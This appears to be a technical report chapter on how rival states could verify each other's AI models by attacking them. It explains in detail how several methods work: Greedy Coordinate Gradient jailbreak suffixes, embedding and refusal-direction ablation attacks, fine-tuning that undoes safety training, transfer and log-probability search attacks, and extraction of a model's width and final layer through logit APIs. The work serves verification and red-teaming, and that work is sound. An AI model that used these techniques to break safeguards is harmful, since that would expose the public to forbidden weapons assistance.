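# Adaptive safety testing between distrustful states: the model access that attacks require and what a tested party would grant

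## Why the tested party's choice of access shapes the test

Adaptive safety testing means checking an AI model by attacking it. The tester sends the model inputs meant to draw out behaviour that its safety rules forbid, and uses each response to build the next input. AI developers already let outside evaluators attack their models before release. Between rival states, each side would be using the method to check a claim that the other has good reason to overstate.

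Suppose two rival states agree that their most capable models must refuse requests for help with biological or chemical weapons, and State A later asks to test State B's model. State A is the *verifier*, the party that checks another's claim about a model. State B is the *tested party*, which decides what the verifier may do with the model and what it may see. State B may hesitate even if it is fully complying with the agreement, because State A's engineers will keep whatever they learn.

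Governments have so far stopped well short of letting each other run these tests. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November 2026 that Washington expected to exchange best practices with Beijing for testing advanced models before release. Ten days later he announced that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how that agreement would work.

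Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask how the United States and China could check each other's compliance, and they assume that well-resourced states will try to cheat. For a model test to count, they want confidence that the verifier is testing the right model, protection for both sides' secrets (the developer's model and the evaluator's questions), and a test that measures the property in dispute. They observe that external evaluations today rest almost entirely on trust that the developer is not acting as an adversary. Even a perfect test of one model has limited reach. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that some checks would miss deployments that are not public, such as large disinformation or cyberattack operations. The narrower problem here is how hard State A can attack the model, and with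 what information, assuming it is testing the right one.

### The weakness of a fixed question list

The easiest test to run uses a fixed set of questions. State A writes five hundred forbidden requests, sends them to the model and counts the refusals. In an ordinary test, though, State B can read the requests as soon as its machines process them. It can then train the model to refuse those requests and close variants, so the model will score very well in the next round however it responds to other forbidden requests.

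This can happen without bad faith. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) studied twelve published defences, most of which had looked nearly unbreakable in their designers' own tests. Attacks adapted to each defence got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The paper attributes part of the problem to overfitting, in which a model trained on a small set of known attacks learns to recognise those particular attacks. In most machine learning, an overfitted model is still useful on familiar cases, but in security the attacker chooses the cases and will choose unfamiliar ones. Drawing on earlier work with image classifiers, the paper says that meaningful robustness has come only from training that searches for new attacks as it runs, and then only against the kinds of attack that the search covered.

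State A could respond by keeping its list secret and using it only once. Secure hardware might even let the questions run without State B reading them, which would deal with the rehearsal problem. But even a secret list measures only how the model responds to requests that somebody thought of beforehand, whereas the agreement is about what a determined person could get out of it. After a refusal, such a person rewords the request or splits it up.

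So the verifier will want *adaptive attacks*, which are searches for inputs that make the model break its rules. Each new attempt depends on the results of earlier ones and on the defence in place. The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempted harmful goals for which the attack gets the forbidden behaviour. The verifier learns very little from a weak attack that fails. A successful attack shows that the model can be broken, but a failed one shows only that this attacker did not manage it with these means. Nasr and colleagues make the same point about all empirical testing, which is why they want the attacker to be as strong as possible.

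### The four-step loop

Adaptive attacks differ a good deal in their machinery, but Nasr and colleagues describe them with one loop of four steps.

1. **Propose.** The attacker produces candidate inputs. Each one sent to the model is a *probe*.
2. **Score.** The attacker measures how close each probe came to the forbidden behaviour.
3. **Select.** The attacker keeps the most promising candidates.
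4. **Update.** The attacker changes the candidates, or the method that generates them, and goes round again.

The proposer may be a gradient calculation, a second language model that learns from its rewards, a genetic algorithm that mutates earlier attempts, or a person. In each case, the attacker learns about the target during the search only through the scoring step. If the scores do not distinguish near misses from hopeless attempts, selection is close to guesswork and the updates have no consistent direction. The tested party shapes the test by deciding what information about the target is available for scoring.

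Seeing what it can withhold takes a little of the model's anatomy. A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes a raw score for every entry in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. These raw scores are the *logits*. A standard formula turns them into probabilities: if token *i* has logit *z<sub>i</sub>*, its probability is

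*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. People often work with the logarithm of the probability, the log-probability, because the numbers are easier to handle.

The *weights* are the numbers, typically billions of them, that training has adjusted and that determine how the model turns an input into logits. Anyone who copies the weights and has suitable software and machines has the model. The *activations* are the intermediate values the model computes between input and logits. A *gradient* lists the rates at which a chosen quantity, such as the log-probability that the model begins to comply, would change in response to a small change in each number in the calculation. Computing a gradient exactly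 requires working backwards through the weights, so it has to be done on a machine that holds them.

Suppose State A sends two probes and the model refuses both in the same words. If State A sees only text, the probes look equally useless. If it also sees log-probabilities, it might find that the value for a compliant opening token was −9 for the first probe and −6 for the second. The token's probability rose about twentyfold, from about 0.01% to about 0.25%, so State A knows to build on the second probe, even though the model would still refuse nearly every time. With gradients, State A can also estimate, before sending another probe, which token change would raise that probability further.

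That example somewhat overstates the advantage of deeper signals. Text gives more than a yes or no, since a refusal may be curt or may reveal half an answer, and a second model can grade the difference. In the search attack by Nasr and colleagues, a critic model gave each attempt a numerical score and written comments. Text-only testing therefore still allows scoring, but more coarsely. It also adds a source of dispute, because automated graders make mistakes and attackers can fool them. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand for this reason, and State B would surely contest a violation that rested on a judgment by State A's grading software. A richer signal also does not guarantee a better attack. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient methods unreliable and generally recommend attacks that work directly on the text.

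### What comes back, and where the model runs

The phrase "access level" covers two matters that State A and State B would have to negotiate separately. The first is the signal that the verifier's code receives, which may be text, scores, or gradients and other internals. The second is the *hosting arrangement*, which is where the model runs during the test and who controls that machine.

Three hosting arrangements matter most. With a *remote interface*, the model stays on State B's servers and State A sends probes over a network. In *on-site testing*, State A's staff or code test the model inside State B's facility. With *escrowed weights*, State B places the weights in a machine or facility that neither side controls alone and that is used only for agreed tests. Scher and Thiergart discuss versions of all three, including inspectors with access to the code, a data centre that both sides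 trust, and processors with a sealed area that runs only code both have approved.

On-site testing and escrow can provide any of the signals. State B could invite inspectors into its building and show them only text on a screen, or it could let their code compute gradients there and search them for storage devices on the way out. A remote interface can also return more than text. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that developers can offer some of the deeper tools this way while keeping the model's weights on their own servers. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper and colleagues (2024) call the fullest version of this access "de facto white-box" access, which lets the auditor indirectly run any process on the system but not copy the weights.

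Treating hosting and signal as separate choices changes what the parties can bargain over. State B presumably fears most that its weights will end up in State A, a risk that depends heavily on hosting. State A worries that the test will be too blunt, which depends on the signal it receives. If State B refuses all "white-box access" to prevent copying, State A loses gradients, even though a different hosting arrangement might have prevented the copying by itself. Hosting can't protect every secret, however, since a rich signal can reveal facts about the model wherever it runs. Hosting also affects whether State A can trust the results. If State B controls the server, it could secretly send State A's probes to a more cautious model, and even detailed scores would then be worthless as evidence about the model State A meant to test.

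### Queries and time

Even with the signal and the hosting settled, State B can weaken the test by limiting the number of queries. An adaptive attack queries the model at every turn of its loop. Nasr and colleagues give the example of Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a gradient attack that takes 500 steps with 512 queries at each. That comes to 256,000 queries to optimise one string of 20 tokens. At ten queries a second the run would take about seven hours, but under a cap of a thousand a day it would take more than eight months. Other methods need far fewer queries. The reinforcement-learning attack by Nasr and colleagues used 32 sessions of five rounds for each sample, or 160 exchanges.

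Time is a separate limit, because people have to study the defence and fit the attack to it. Charnock and colleagues report that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, yet external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about one week. They add that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new methods or repeat failed tests. The developer had chosen to admit the Claude evaluators, so a hostile state could hardly count on more time unless the agreement specified it.

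The agreement would probably also have to specify how much attack effort a model must withstand. If strong attackers get past nearly every defence they try, State A may well break a model that State B built in good faith, so a break alone would not show whether State B had cheated or had honestly used ordinary safeguards. State A would learn more from the number of probes and days the break took. An agreement that says only that a model "must refuse" could easily lead to a dispute after the first test.

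### Conflicting labels

Readers should check what each writer means by "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box", because usage varies. Nasr and colleagues classify an attacker who sees logits as "blackbox (with logits)". Charnock and colleagues call the same access grey-box, and Casper and colleagues also classify access to sampling probabilities as grey-box. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) uses "black-box" only for access to outputs alone and treats access to log-probabilities as a separate category. A treaty clause that granted "black-box access" could therefore mean two quite different tests.

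Three plainer terms avoid the problem, and the chapters below keep to them.

| Term used below | What the verifier gets | Nasr and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only access | The final output and nothing else | Black-box (generation only) | Black-box |
| Score access | Also logits or log-probabilities | Black-box (with logits) | Grey-box |
| Weight access | Code that can compute gradients, read activations or fine-tune the model (train it further) | White-box | White-box for gradients; partly grey-box for activations and fine-tuning |

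The last row also combines types of access that Charnock and colleagues separate. They count some views of activations, and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, as grey-box access. They reserve white-box access for full access to the internals and for fine-tuning with a training objective the evaluator chooses. Here all of these fall under weight access, because each needs a machine that works directly with the weights. Weight access does not imply that the verifier holds a copy of the weights. Charnock and colleagues also include the model's written reasoning in black-box access, while text-only access, as defined here, excludes it.

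## Attacks that need the weights: gradients, activations and fine-tuning

Gradient attacks first became common against image classifiers. An attacker can change each pixel slightly, so a program can follow the gradient in small steps until the classifier makes a mistake. Text can't be changed in small steps, because a token is either in the input or not. In *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) solved this by adjusting a set of probabilities for each position in the text and drawing real tokens from them at the end. Against BERT, an early language model used here to sort news articles by topic, their attack cut accuracy from about 95% to 2.5%.

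Chat models resisted the same method much better. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried it on two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, and it never got either model to produce the exact forbidden text they wanted. Their own algorithm, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), often did.

### One step of Greedy Coordinate Gradient

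GCG leaves the forbidden request unchanged and adds a *suffix*, a string of 20 tokens that usually reads as nonsense. The attacker then improves the suffix one token at a time.

Improvement needs a measure, so the attacker first picks a target opening, a short phrase in which the model agrees to the request and restates it. If *x* is the whole input and *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y<sub>H</sub>* are the tokens of that opening, the *loss* is the negative log-probability of the opening:

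*L*(*x*) = −Σ<sub>h</sub> log *p*(*y<sub>h</sub>* | *x*, *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>h−1</sub>)

A loss of zero would mean that the model is certain to begin this way. Zou and colleagues target the opening because a request has many possible full answers, and because a model that has begun to agree usually goes on to comply. They target more than the first word because a suffix could produce an agreeable first word by changing the subject. A low loss does not by itself prove a violation, since a model can agree in its first sentence and then say nothing useful.

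Next comes the gradient. Inside the software, the token at each position is a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, holding a 1 for the token that is there and 0 everywhere else. The model uses that list to look up the token's *embedding*, the row of numbers that the network actually processes. Working backwards from the loss through the weights gives a gradient for every entry in the list, including the entries of tokens that are not in the suffix. *TAO-Attack* (2026), a later variant of GCG, spells out what that number is:

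*g<sub>i</sub>*(*v*) = **e**<sub>v</sub> · ∇<sub>i</sub>*L*

Here **e**<sub>v</sub> is the embedding of candidate token *v*, and ∇<sub>i</sub>*L* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding now at position *i*. Swapping the current token *u* for *v* should change the loss by roughly *g<sub>i</sub>*(*v*) − *g<sub>i</sub>*(*u*). Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so a 20-token suffix allows about 640,000 single-token swaps, and one backward pass is enough to estimate how each would change the loss.

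The attacker keeps the 256 most promising tokens for each position, a shortlist of 5,120 swaps, and draws 512 of them at random. The attacker then runs the model forwards on each altered input to get its exact loss, makes the swap with the lowest loss, and starts the next step from there.

Most of these parts are older than GCG. Zou and colleagues built on AutoPrompt, a 2020 method that picks one position in advance and tries swaps only there, whereas GCG considers every position at once. With the same number of exact evaluations per step, this change raised the success rate for making a model output an exact forbidden string from 25% to 88% on Vicuna and from 3% to 57% on Llama 2.

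### A toy example

Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, A, B, C and D, and the suffix has two positions, which now hold B and D. The loss is 6.0, so the model would give the target opening with a probability of about 0.25%. The backward pass returns these invented gradients:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 (now B) | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.5 | +1.0 |
| Position 2 (now D) | +0.8 | −0.7 | −0.2 | +0.3 |

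Replacing B with C at position 1 should change the loss by −2.5 − 0.5 = −3.0. If the shortlist holds two tokens per position, it contains C and A for position 1, and B and C for position 2. The attacker runs the model on all four substitutions.

| Swap | Loss predicted from the gradient | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|
| Position 1, B to C | 3.0 | 6.4 |
| Position 1, B to A | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| Position 2, D to B | 5.0 | 4.6 |
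| Position 2, D to C | 5.5 | 5.8 |

The swap with the best predicted effect actually lowers the probability of the target opening, so the attacker takes the third swap, which raises it to about 1%.

The predictions go wrong because a gradient describes a very small change, such as from an input that is all B to one that is 99% B and 1% C. No text corresponds to that mixture, and the slope of the loss may have changed completely by the time the input is all C. *TAO-Attack* also points out that the product **e**<sub>v</sub> · ∇<sub>i</sub>*L* can be large either because the candidate lies in a good direction or simply because it lies far away, and GCG's ranking does not distinguish the two. A slope measured at the starting point is also least reliable for distant candidates.

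Exact re-scoring identifies bad swaps on the shortlist, but the attacker still misses any good swap that the gradient estimates excluded. If changing D to A at position 2 had an exact loss of 4.0, the attacker wouldn't discover it, because only shortlisted swaps are re-scored.

### Which part needs the weights

Only the gradient requires access to the weights. Re-scoring requires the log-probability of each token in the target opening, which State B could return without giving State A's code access to the weights. But State B would have to return values for tokens that State A chooses. These tokens are very unlikely at the start of an attack, so a service that reports only the few most probable tokens would often omit them.

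Gradients account for well under 1% of the attack's computation. Each suffix takes 256,000 exact evaluations but only 500 gradients, one per step, and by the usual rule of thumb a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward one. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026), a run of some 205,000 evaluations against a model with 4 billion weights took about an hour and a half on one Nvidia H200 processor. Computation grows roughly in line with the number of weights in use, so a model a hundred times larger might take 150 processor-hours per suffix. An attacker can reduce the computation per request by optimising one suffix for many requests. Zou and colleagues did this with 25 requests on Llama 2, and the resulting suffix also worked on 84% of 100 new ones.

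Several papers examine whether attacks need the gradient. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces it with a predicted gradient, which can be inexact because the attack still uses the true loss to choose each swap. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) drops direct gradient access and uses another kind of language model to guide the search. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) reports that GCG did not significantly outperform an unguided greedy search with the same starting point, number of steps and number of candidates.

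Hofer and colleagues found a similar result in tests of *prompt injection*, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email. When they filled the shortlist at random and left the rest of GCG unchanged, the attack succeeded about 33% of the time, compared with about 25% when they used gradients to fill it.

The experiments that change only the shortlist suggest that the gradient adds little. *Claudini* (2026) seems to show the opposite, but it is weaker evidence on this question. It ran 33 published attacks with equal computing budgets and measured how well each could force a model to output ten random tokens. GCG ended with an average loss of 4.43, while the four gradient-free methods ended between 10.5 and 15.7. But those four differ from GCG in many ways besides lacking the gradient, and *Claudini* had removed the features that some of them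 use to get past refusals. Random tokens are also an unusually hard target, since nothing in ordinary language makes them likely. The shortlist experiments are few, however, and they concern prompt injection, so State A would be taking a risk if it gave up gradients because of them. Its alternative would be a random search on log-probabilities, which needs score access and many queries.

### How much better the successors are

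*Claudini* also has the broadest comparison of GCG with the attacks derived from it. The researchers had AI coding agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.6, write new attacks using the code and results of the published ones. The losses below are averages over five small open models, and lower is better for the attacker.

| Attack in *Claudini* | Average loss |
|---|---|
| GCG, original settings | 4.43 |
| Best published successor, original settings | 3.23 |
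| GCG after automatic tuning of its settings | 3.26 |
| Best published successor after the same tuning | 2.51 |
| Best attacks written by the AI agents | 1.85 |

About three years of published improvements thus helped roughly as much as tuning the original GCG. The agents did better, mostly by recombining known methods, and their strongest attacks used the earlier token-mixing approach of Guo and colleagues. The gain was uneven, and on Llama-2-7B both attacks that tied for the best average did slightly worse than untuned GCG.

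The agents' attacks still outperformed published ones in more realistic tests. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that screens messages for other models. The best published attack got it to pass 48% of 40 requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the best agent-written attack got it to pass 80%. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model hardened against prompt injection, success rose from 82% to 100%, although the attacker only had to make the model print one fixed word, which is much easier than getting usable weapons advice out of a model.

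Researchers are still developing GCG. *Breadth Beats Depth* (September 2026) keeps its way of choosing swaps but changes how the attacker selects suffixes from many short runs and continues them. *Claudini* argues that a defence should at least survive attacks that an AI agent has developed against it. State A could meet that standard only if its agents had gradients and a large computing budget throughout the attacks' development.

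### Inputs that nobody can type

Much of the difficulty in GCG comes from the requirement that the result consist of real tokens. With weight access, the verifier can drop that requirement and feed the network embeddings that match no token. Each number in the input can then change in small steps, so ordinary gradient descent works. Guo and colleagues use an intermediate method, in which each position holds a probability-weighted mixture of token embeddings during the search and the attacker converts the mixture to text afterwards.

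Every prompt is a sequence of embeddings, so a search over embeddings covers everything a user could type, along with a much larger set of inputs that match no text. If a thorough search finds nothing, State A has better grounds for confidence than any number of failed prompts would give it. A successful attack is harder to interpret. State A would learn that the model's refusals can be overcome, but not whether a typed prompt could do it, and State B could fairly reply that no user of its service can send such an input.

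### Altering the activations

A verifier can also leave the input alone and change what happens inside the model. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, describe the best-known version, which they credit to Arditi and colleagues (2024). The verifier runs the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and records the activations at one layer. The difference between the two averages is the *refusal direction*:

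**r** = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests

Adding **r** to the activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse fewer harmful ones. One way to subtract it is to remove whatever part of an activation **a** lies along **r**:

**a**′ = **a** − (**a** · **r** / ‖**r**‖²) **r**

If **r** points along the first axis, for instance, the edit changes an activation of (3, 1) to (0, 1). *Efficient Refusal Ablation in LLM through Optimal Transport* (2026) treats such edits as more general than suffixes, which attackers must fit to particular prompts.

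It is hard to tell from a model's answers alone whether it is refusing a question or doesn't know the answer. If State B's model refuses a question about weapons, then answers it expertly once State A's code has removed the refusal direction, the model already had the knowledge. That contradicts State B if it claimed that its model lacks the knowledge, but not if it claimed only that the model refuses, since ordinary users can't make the edit. A nonsensical answer is weak evidence either way, because the edit may have damaged the model.

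Activations are useful even when the verifier only reads them. Ball and colleagues measure how far a suffix pushes the model's activations away from the refusal direction, which could show that an attack is making progress while the model still refuses outright. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) bases a suffix search on activations to detect such progress.

### Fine-tuning to see whether an ability returns

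Suppose State B says that its developer has trained dangerous biological knowledge out of the model. Prompting can test only whether the model shows that knowledge now. If State A is allowed to fine-tune, it can briefly train a copy of the model inside the agreed facility on examples of the missing behaviour and check how much of the knowledge returns.

Fine-tuning can easily undo safety training. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) summarises three earlier studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples substantially weakened a model's refusals. It ranks fine-tuning as the most invasive kind of weight-based attack and the one with the longest-lasting effects. The three studies are about refusals, however, and restoring knowledge that a developer has tried to remove is a different and probably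 harder task.

State B's obvious defence is that State A taught the model what it then claimed to find. State A could test the fine-tuned model on matters that the fine-tuning examples did not cover. If the model answers correctly, the training can hardly have supplied those answers. State A could also give the same training to a comparison model that never had the knowledge. If State B's model improves far sooner, it was probably recovering knowledge it already had. A failure to recover the ability is weaker evidence, because someone with more data or time might still succeed.

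A fine-tuning test suits a promise that the model *cannot* help with weapons much better than a promise that it *will not*. It is also the right test if the parties fear theft, since a thief who has the weights can fine-tune them at leisure. However, the test creates a copy of State B's model with its safety training removed, and State B will want to see that copy erased when the test ends.

### Borrowing gradients from another model

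Fine-tuning and edits to activations apply to one particular set of weights, but a suffix is text and can be entered into any model. State A can therefore run GCG on a *surrogate model*, whose weights it already has, and send only the finished suffix to State B. The test then requires text-only access.

In 2023, Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open models, and tried them on commercial models with 388 harmful requests. Counting a request as a success if any of several suffixes worked, they reached 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% on Claude 2. (Elsewhere the paper gives 87.9% and 53.6% for the two GPT models.) Without suffixes, the requests succeeded 1.8% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 8% on GPT-4. After a point, further optimisation could make the suffixes transfer less well because they became too closely fitted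 to the open models.

The paper suggests that the GPT models were easy targets because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's outputs. If so, gradients from a surrogate model are useful when its refusal mechanism resembles the target's, and later evidence broadly supports this. Ball and colleagues generated 10,000 suffixes on each of four small open models. The suffixes that pushed activations most strongly away from the refusal direction transferred best. Suffixes from Llama 3.2, the better-guarded model, also worked more often on Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's did on Llama. A developer may be able to remove the resemblance deliberately. *Snare* (2026) reports almost no transfer in either direction between ordinary models and versions of the same models with its defence.

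Transferred attacks have done much worse on recent commercial models than they did in 2023. Hofer and colleagues optimised prompt injections on Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, and kept only the tasks on which the injections worked at least some of the time. On larger Qwen3 models, up to 235 billion weights, the injections still succeeded in about 22% to 36% of attempts. On GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 they succeeded in fewer than 2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception, at up to 7.7%. The tests covered only prompt injection and used one very small surrogate, so attacks on refusals might transfer better from a larger one. *Claudini* also reports success on new models, but this is consistent with these results because it transferred the attack algorithm, which still computed fresh gradients on each new target.

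How far State A can rely on suffixes optimized on other models therefore depends on what State B has already published. If State B's developer has released a small model from the same family, State A has a decent surrogate and loses less when State B refuses weight access. If the tested model has no open relatives, the failure of a suffix optimized elsewhere is almost no evidence that the model is safe, and a serious gradient attack would have to run on a machine that holds the model's own weights.

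## Attacks that need token scores, and what the scores reveal about the model

State A needs the weights to compute gradients, but it can attack without gradients if State B's server returns token scores. State A changes the input, checks the scores to see whether the answer it wants became more likely, and keeps the change if it did. Wu and colleagues treat output probabilities as partial access to the model's internals and therefore class such attacks as white-box, although the attacks need only the scores.

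### Random search

A simple version comes from Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*. The attacker places the forbidden request inside a hand-written prompt, adds a suffix of 25 tokens, and then repeats three steps:

1. Replace a few neighbouring tokens at a random place in the suffix.
2. Send the new input and read the log-probability that the answer begins with a particular agreeable word.
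3. Keep the new suffix if the log-probability rose, and otherwise go back to the old one.

The researchers allowed up to 10,000 rounds and ten fresh starts, though one start was usually enough. At one query a round, 10,000 rounds use about 4% as many queries as a standard run of Greedy Coordinate Gradient.

The search needs only the log-probability of one token at the first position of the answer. OpenAI's service at the time showed scores for only the 20 most probable tokens, but Andriushchenko and colleagues found that they could often get the needed token into the top 20 by rewording the prompt.

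They tested the attack on 50 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the answers. For the last column, they also started the search from a suffix that had already worked on an easier request.

| Model | Prompt alone | With random search | With a suffix from an easier request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | not reported | 96% |
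| GPT-4o, with its own prompt | 72% | not reported | 100% |

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are historical, and a top grade from GPT-4 did not always mean that the answer would have helped a criminal. A quick reading of the figures also overstates how much the token scores contributed. The prompt alone succeeded against GPT-3.5 Turbo every time. On R2D2, a model trained by its developers to resist Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the usual prompt and the search together reached only 12%. A different prompt, containing an example of the unwanted behaviour, reached 90% without the search and 100% with it.

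Anthropic did not provide log-probabilities for its Claude models, so the researchers could not run the search on them. They still reached 100% attack success on every Claude model they tried, mostly through a feature that let them write the first words of the model's answer. They warn that GPT-4, which judged the answers, counted several failed attacks on Claude 2.1 as successes. Suffixes found on GPT-4 also worked on some Claude models but failed completely on Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus. State B therefore can't assume that a model is hard to attack just because its server hides the scores. State A should review all the interface features before it bargains over any of them.

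### Beam search

Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute*, build the suffix from left to right instead of revising a complete one. Their attack, BEAST, keeps a small set of partial suffixes, called a beam. In each round it extends each one by a token, trying several candidates drawn from the target model's predictions so that the suffix stays fairly readable. It then scores each extended suffix by the *perplexity* of a target opening, exp(*L*/*H*), where *L* is the loss that Greedy Coordinate Gradient minimises and *H* is the number of tokens in the opening.

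BEAST keeps the extensions with the lowest perplexity and starts the next round from them. With a beam of 15, 15 extensions of each beam member and a 40-token suffix, it scores nearly 9,000 candidates.

On Vicuna-7B, the attack succeeded on 89% of requests within one minute on a single graphics processor, whereas a gradient-based attack needed more than an hour to reach 70%. On Llama-2-7B, it succeeded on only 9% after one minute and 12% after two. Random search eventually broke the same Llama model on every request, so the low success rate probably reflects the time limit more than what an attacker can do with scores. The test was lenient, since Sadasivan and colleagues counted a success if any of five answers lacked a stock refusal phrase, but human raters agreed closely with that count on a sample from Vicuna.

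BEAST needs more from the server than random search does. State A would need the model's next-token predictions in the middle of State A's own message. It would also need a score for every token of the target opening, as in Greedy Coordinate Gradient. Commercial chat services normally score only the tokens that the model generates, so State B would have to build a special interface for BEAST, while an ordinary one might be enough for random search.

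### What one reading is worth

Suppose a change to the suffix doubles the chance of a forbidden answer, from 0.1% to 0.2%. With text-only access, State A has to send each version many times and count the forbidden answers. If it accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and wants an 80% chance of noticing the real one, the standard formula gives the number of samples for each version:

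*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.001 × 0.999 + 0.002 × 0.998) / (0.002 − 0.001)² ≈ 23,500

State A would count about 24 forbidden answers with the old suffix and 47 with the new one. If it could read the log probability directly, a single query for each suffix would give −6.91 for the old one and −6.21 for the new one. At ten queries a second, testing 10,000 changes would take about 17 minutes with direct readings and about nine months by counting, even if State A reused the count for the current suffix each time.

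This comparison assumes that State A can judge success from one known sequence of tokens, but forbidden answers come in many wordings. Random search uses the first word as a proxy for all of them, so State A still has to read the model's output. A sensible text-only attacker would also look for large improvements, or have a second model grade the refusals, instead of counting successes to detect tiny improvements. By the same formula, telling a 0.1% success rate from a 10% one takes only about 73 samples of each version.

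Token scores also have to be repeatable. When Andriushchenko and colleagues sent GPT-4 Turbo the same query 1,000 times with every random setting fixed, the log-probability varied. This made their search somewhat less effective because it sometimes kept a change that had scored well only by chance.

In measurements from 2025, access to scores reduced the number of queries about tenfold, far less than the reduction by a factor of thousands in the example. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, attacked seven models and estimated how many bits of information about the attack's success each response carried. Adaptive attacks needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the answer, about a hundred when they also saw logits, and a few dozen when they saw the model's full written reasoning. Doubling the information per response roughly halved the number of queries. Logits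 made no difference to attacks that only paraphrased a fixed request until it worked, because those attacks didn't use them.

These counts deserve more trust than the theory offered to explain them, because the proof concerns an attacker learning a fixed hidden fact, while a jailbreaker is looking for an input that works. The experiments also have limits. Kaneko and Baldwin stopped each attack at 2,000 queries and counted a jailbreak whenever an automatic filter flagged the answer as harmful. Still, the figures for written reasoning should worry State B. If it withholds scores and offers the model's reasoning as a harmless substitute, it may help the attacker more.

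### Why scores expose the model's width

State B has its own reason to refuse scores, which is that they carry information about the model's construction. Just before a language model produces its logits, it has condensed the text so far into a list of *d* numbers, the *hidden vector* **h**. The number *d* is the model's *width*, and developers often keep it secret because it hints at the model's size. A fixed matrix **W**, with one row for each token in the vocabulary, then turns the hidden vector into the logits:

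**ℓ** = **W** **h**

Only **h** changes from one input to the next. Take a model with a vocabulary of four tokens and a width of two, and suppose the rows of **W** are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Three inputs might give these results:

| Hidden vector (secret) | Logits (visible to State A) |
|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (2, 1, 3, 1) |
| (0, 3) | (0, 3, 3, −3) |
| (4, −1) | (4, −1, 3, 5) |

The third list of logits is twice the first minus the second. If State A sent a thousand more inputs, every new list would also be a combination of the first two. The number of lists that are independent in this sense is the *rank* of the collection. Here the rank is two, which is the width, so State A has found the width without seeing **W** or **h**.

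The same argument holds at full size. Llama 7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, so the rank of its outputs stops growing at 4,096 however many inputs the attacker sends. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this to estimate the width of six open models. For five of them, the estimate was within one of the true width. For the sixth, a small version of GPT-2, they got 757 instead of 768 because the model hardly used the other eleven dimensions.

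State A can also use the logits to recover **W** multiplied by an unknown *d* × *d* matrix, which gives it the right columns mixed together in unknown proportions. No number of queries removes the mixing completely, because models with differently mixed final layers can give identical outputs.

### What researchers took from production models

Carlini and colleagues knew of no production service that returned every logit. But OpenAI and Google returned the top few log-probabilities and also offered a *logit bias*, a setting that lets a customer add a number to the logit of any chosen token. An attacker can use the bias to raise a token into the top few, so that the service reports its score. Suppose the most probable token is R, and the attacker adds 20 to the logit of an unlikely token. If the service then reports −3.00 for R and −0.05 for the unlikely token, the unlikely token's logit is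 2.95 above R's with the bias, and so 17.05 below R's without it. If the service reports five scores, an attacker can measure four tokens per query, using R as the reference, and repeat this until the whole vocabulary is covered.

OpenAI gave the researchers permission to try this on five of its models and confirmed the widths they found. The table shows four of the five.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final layer |
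|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
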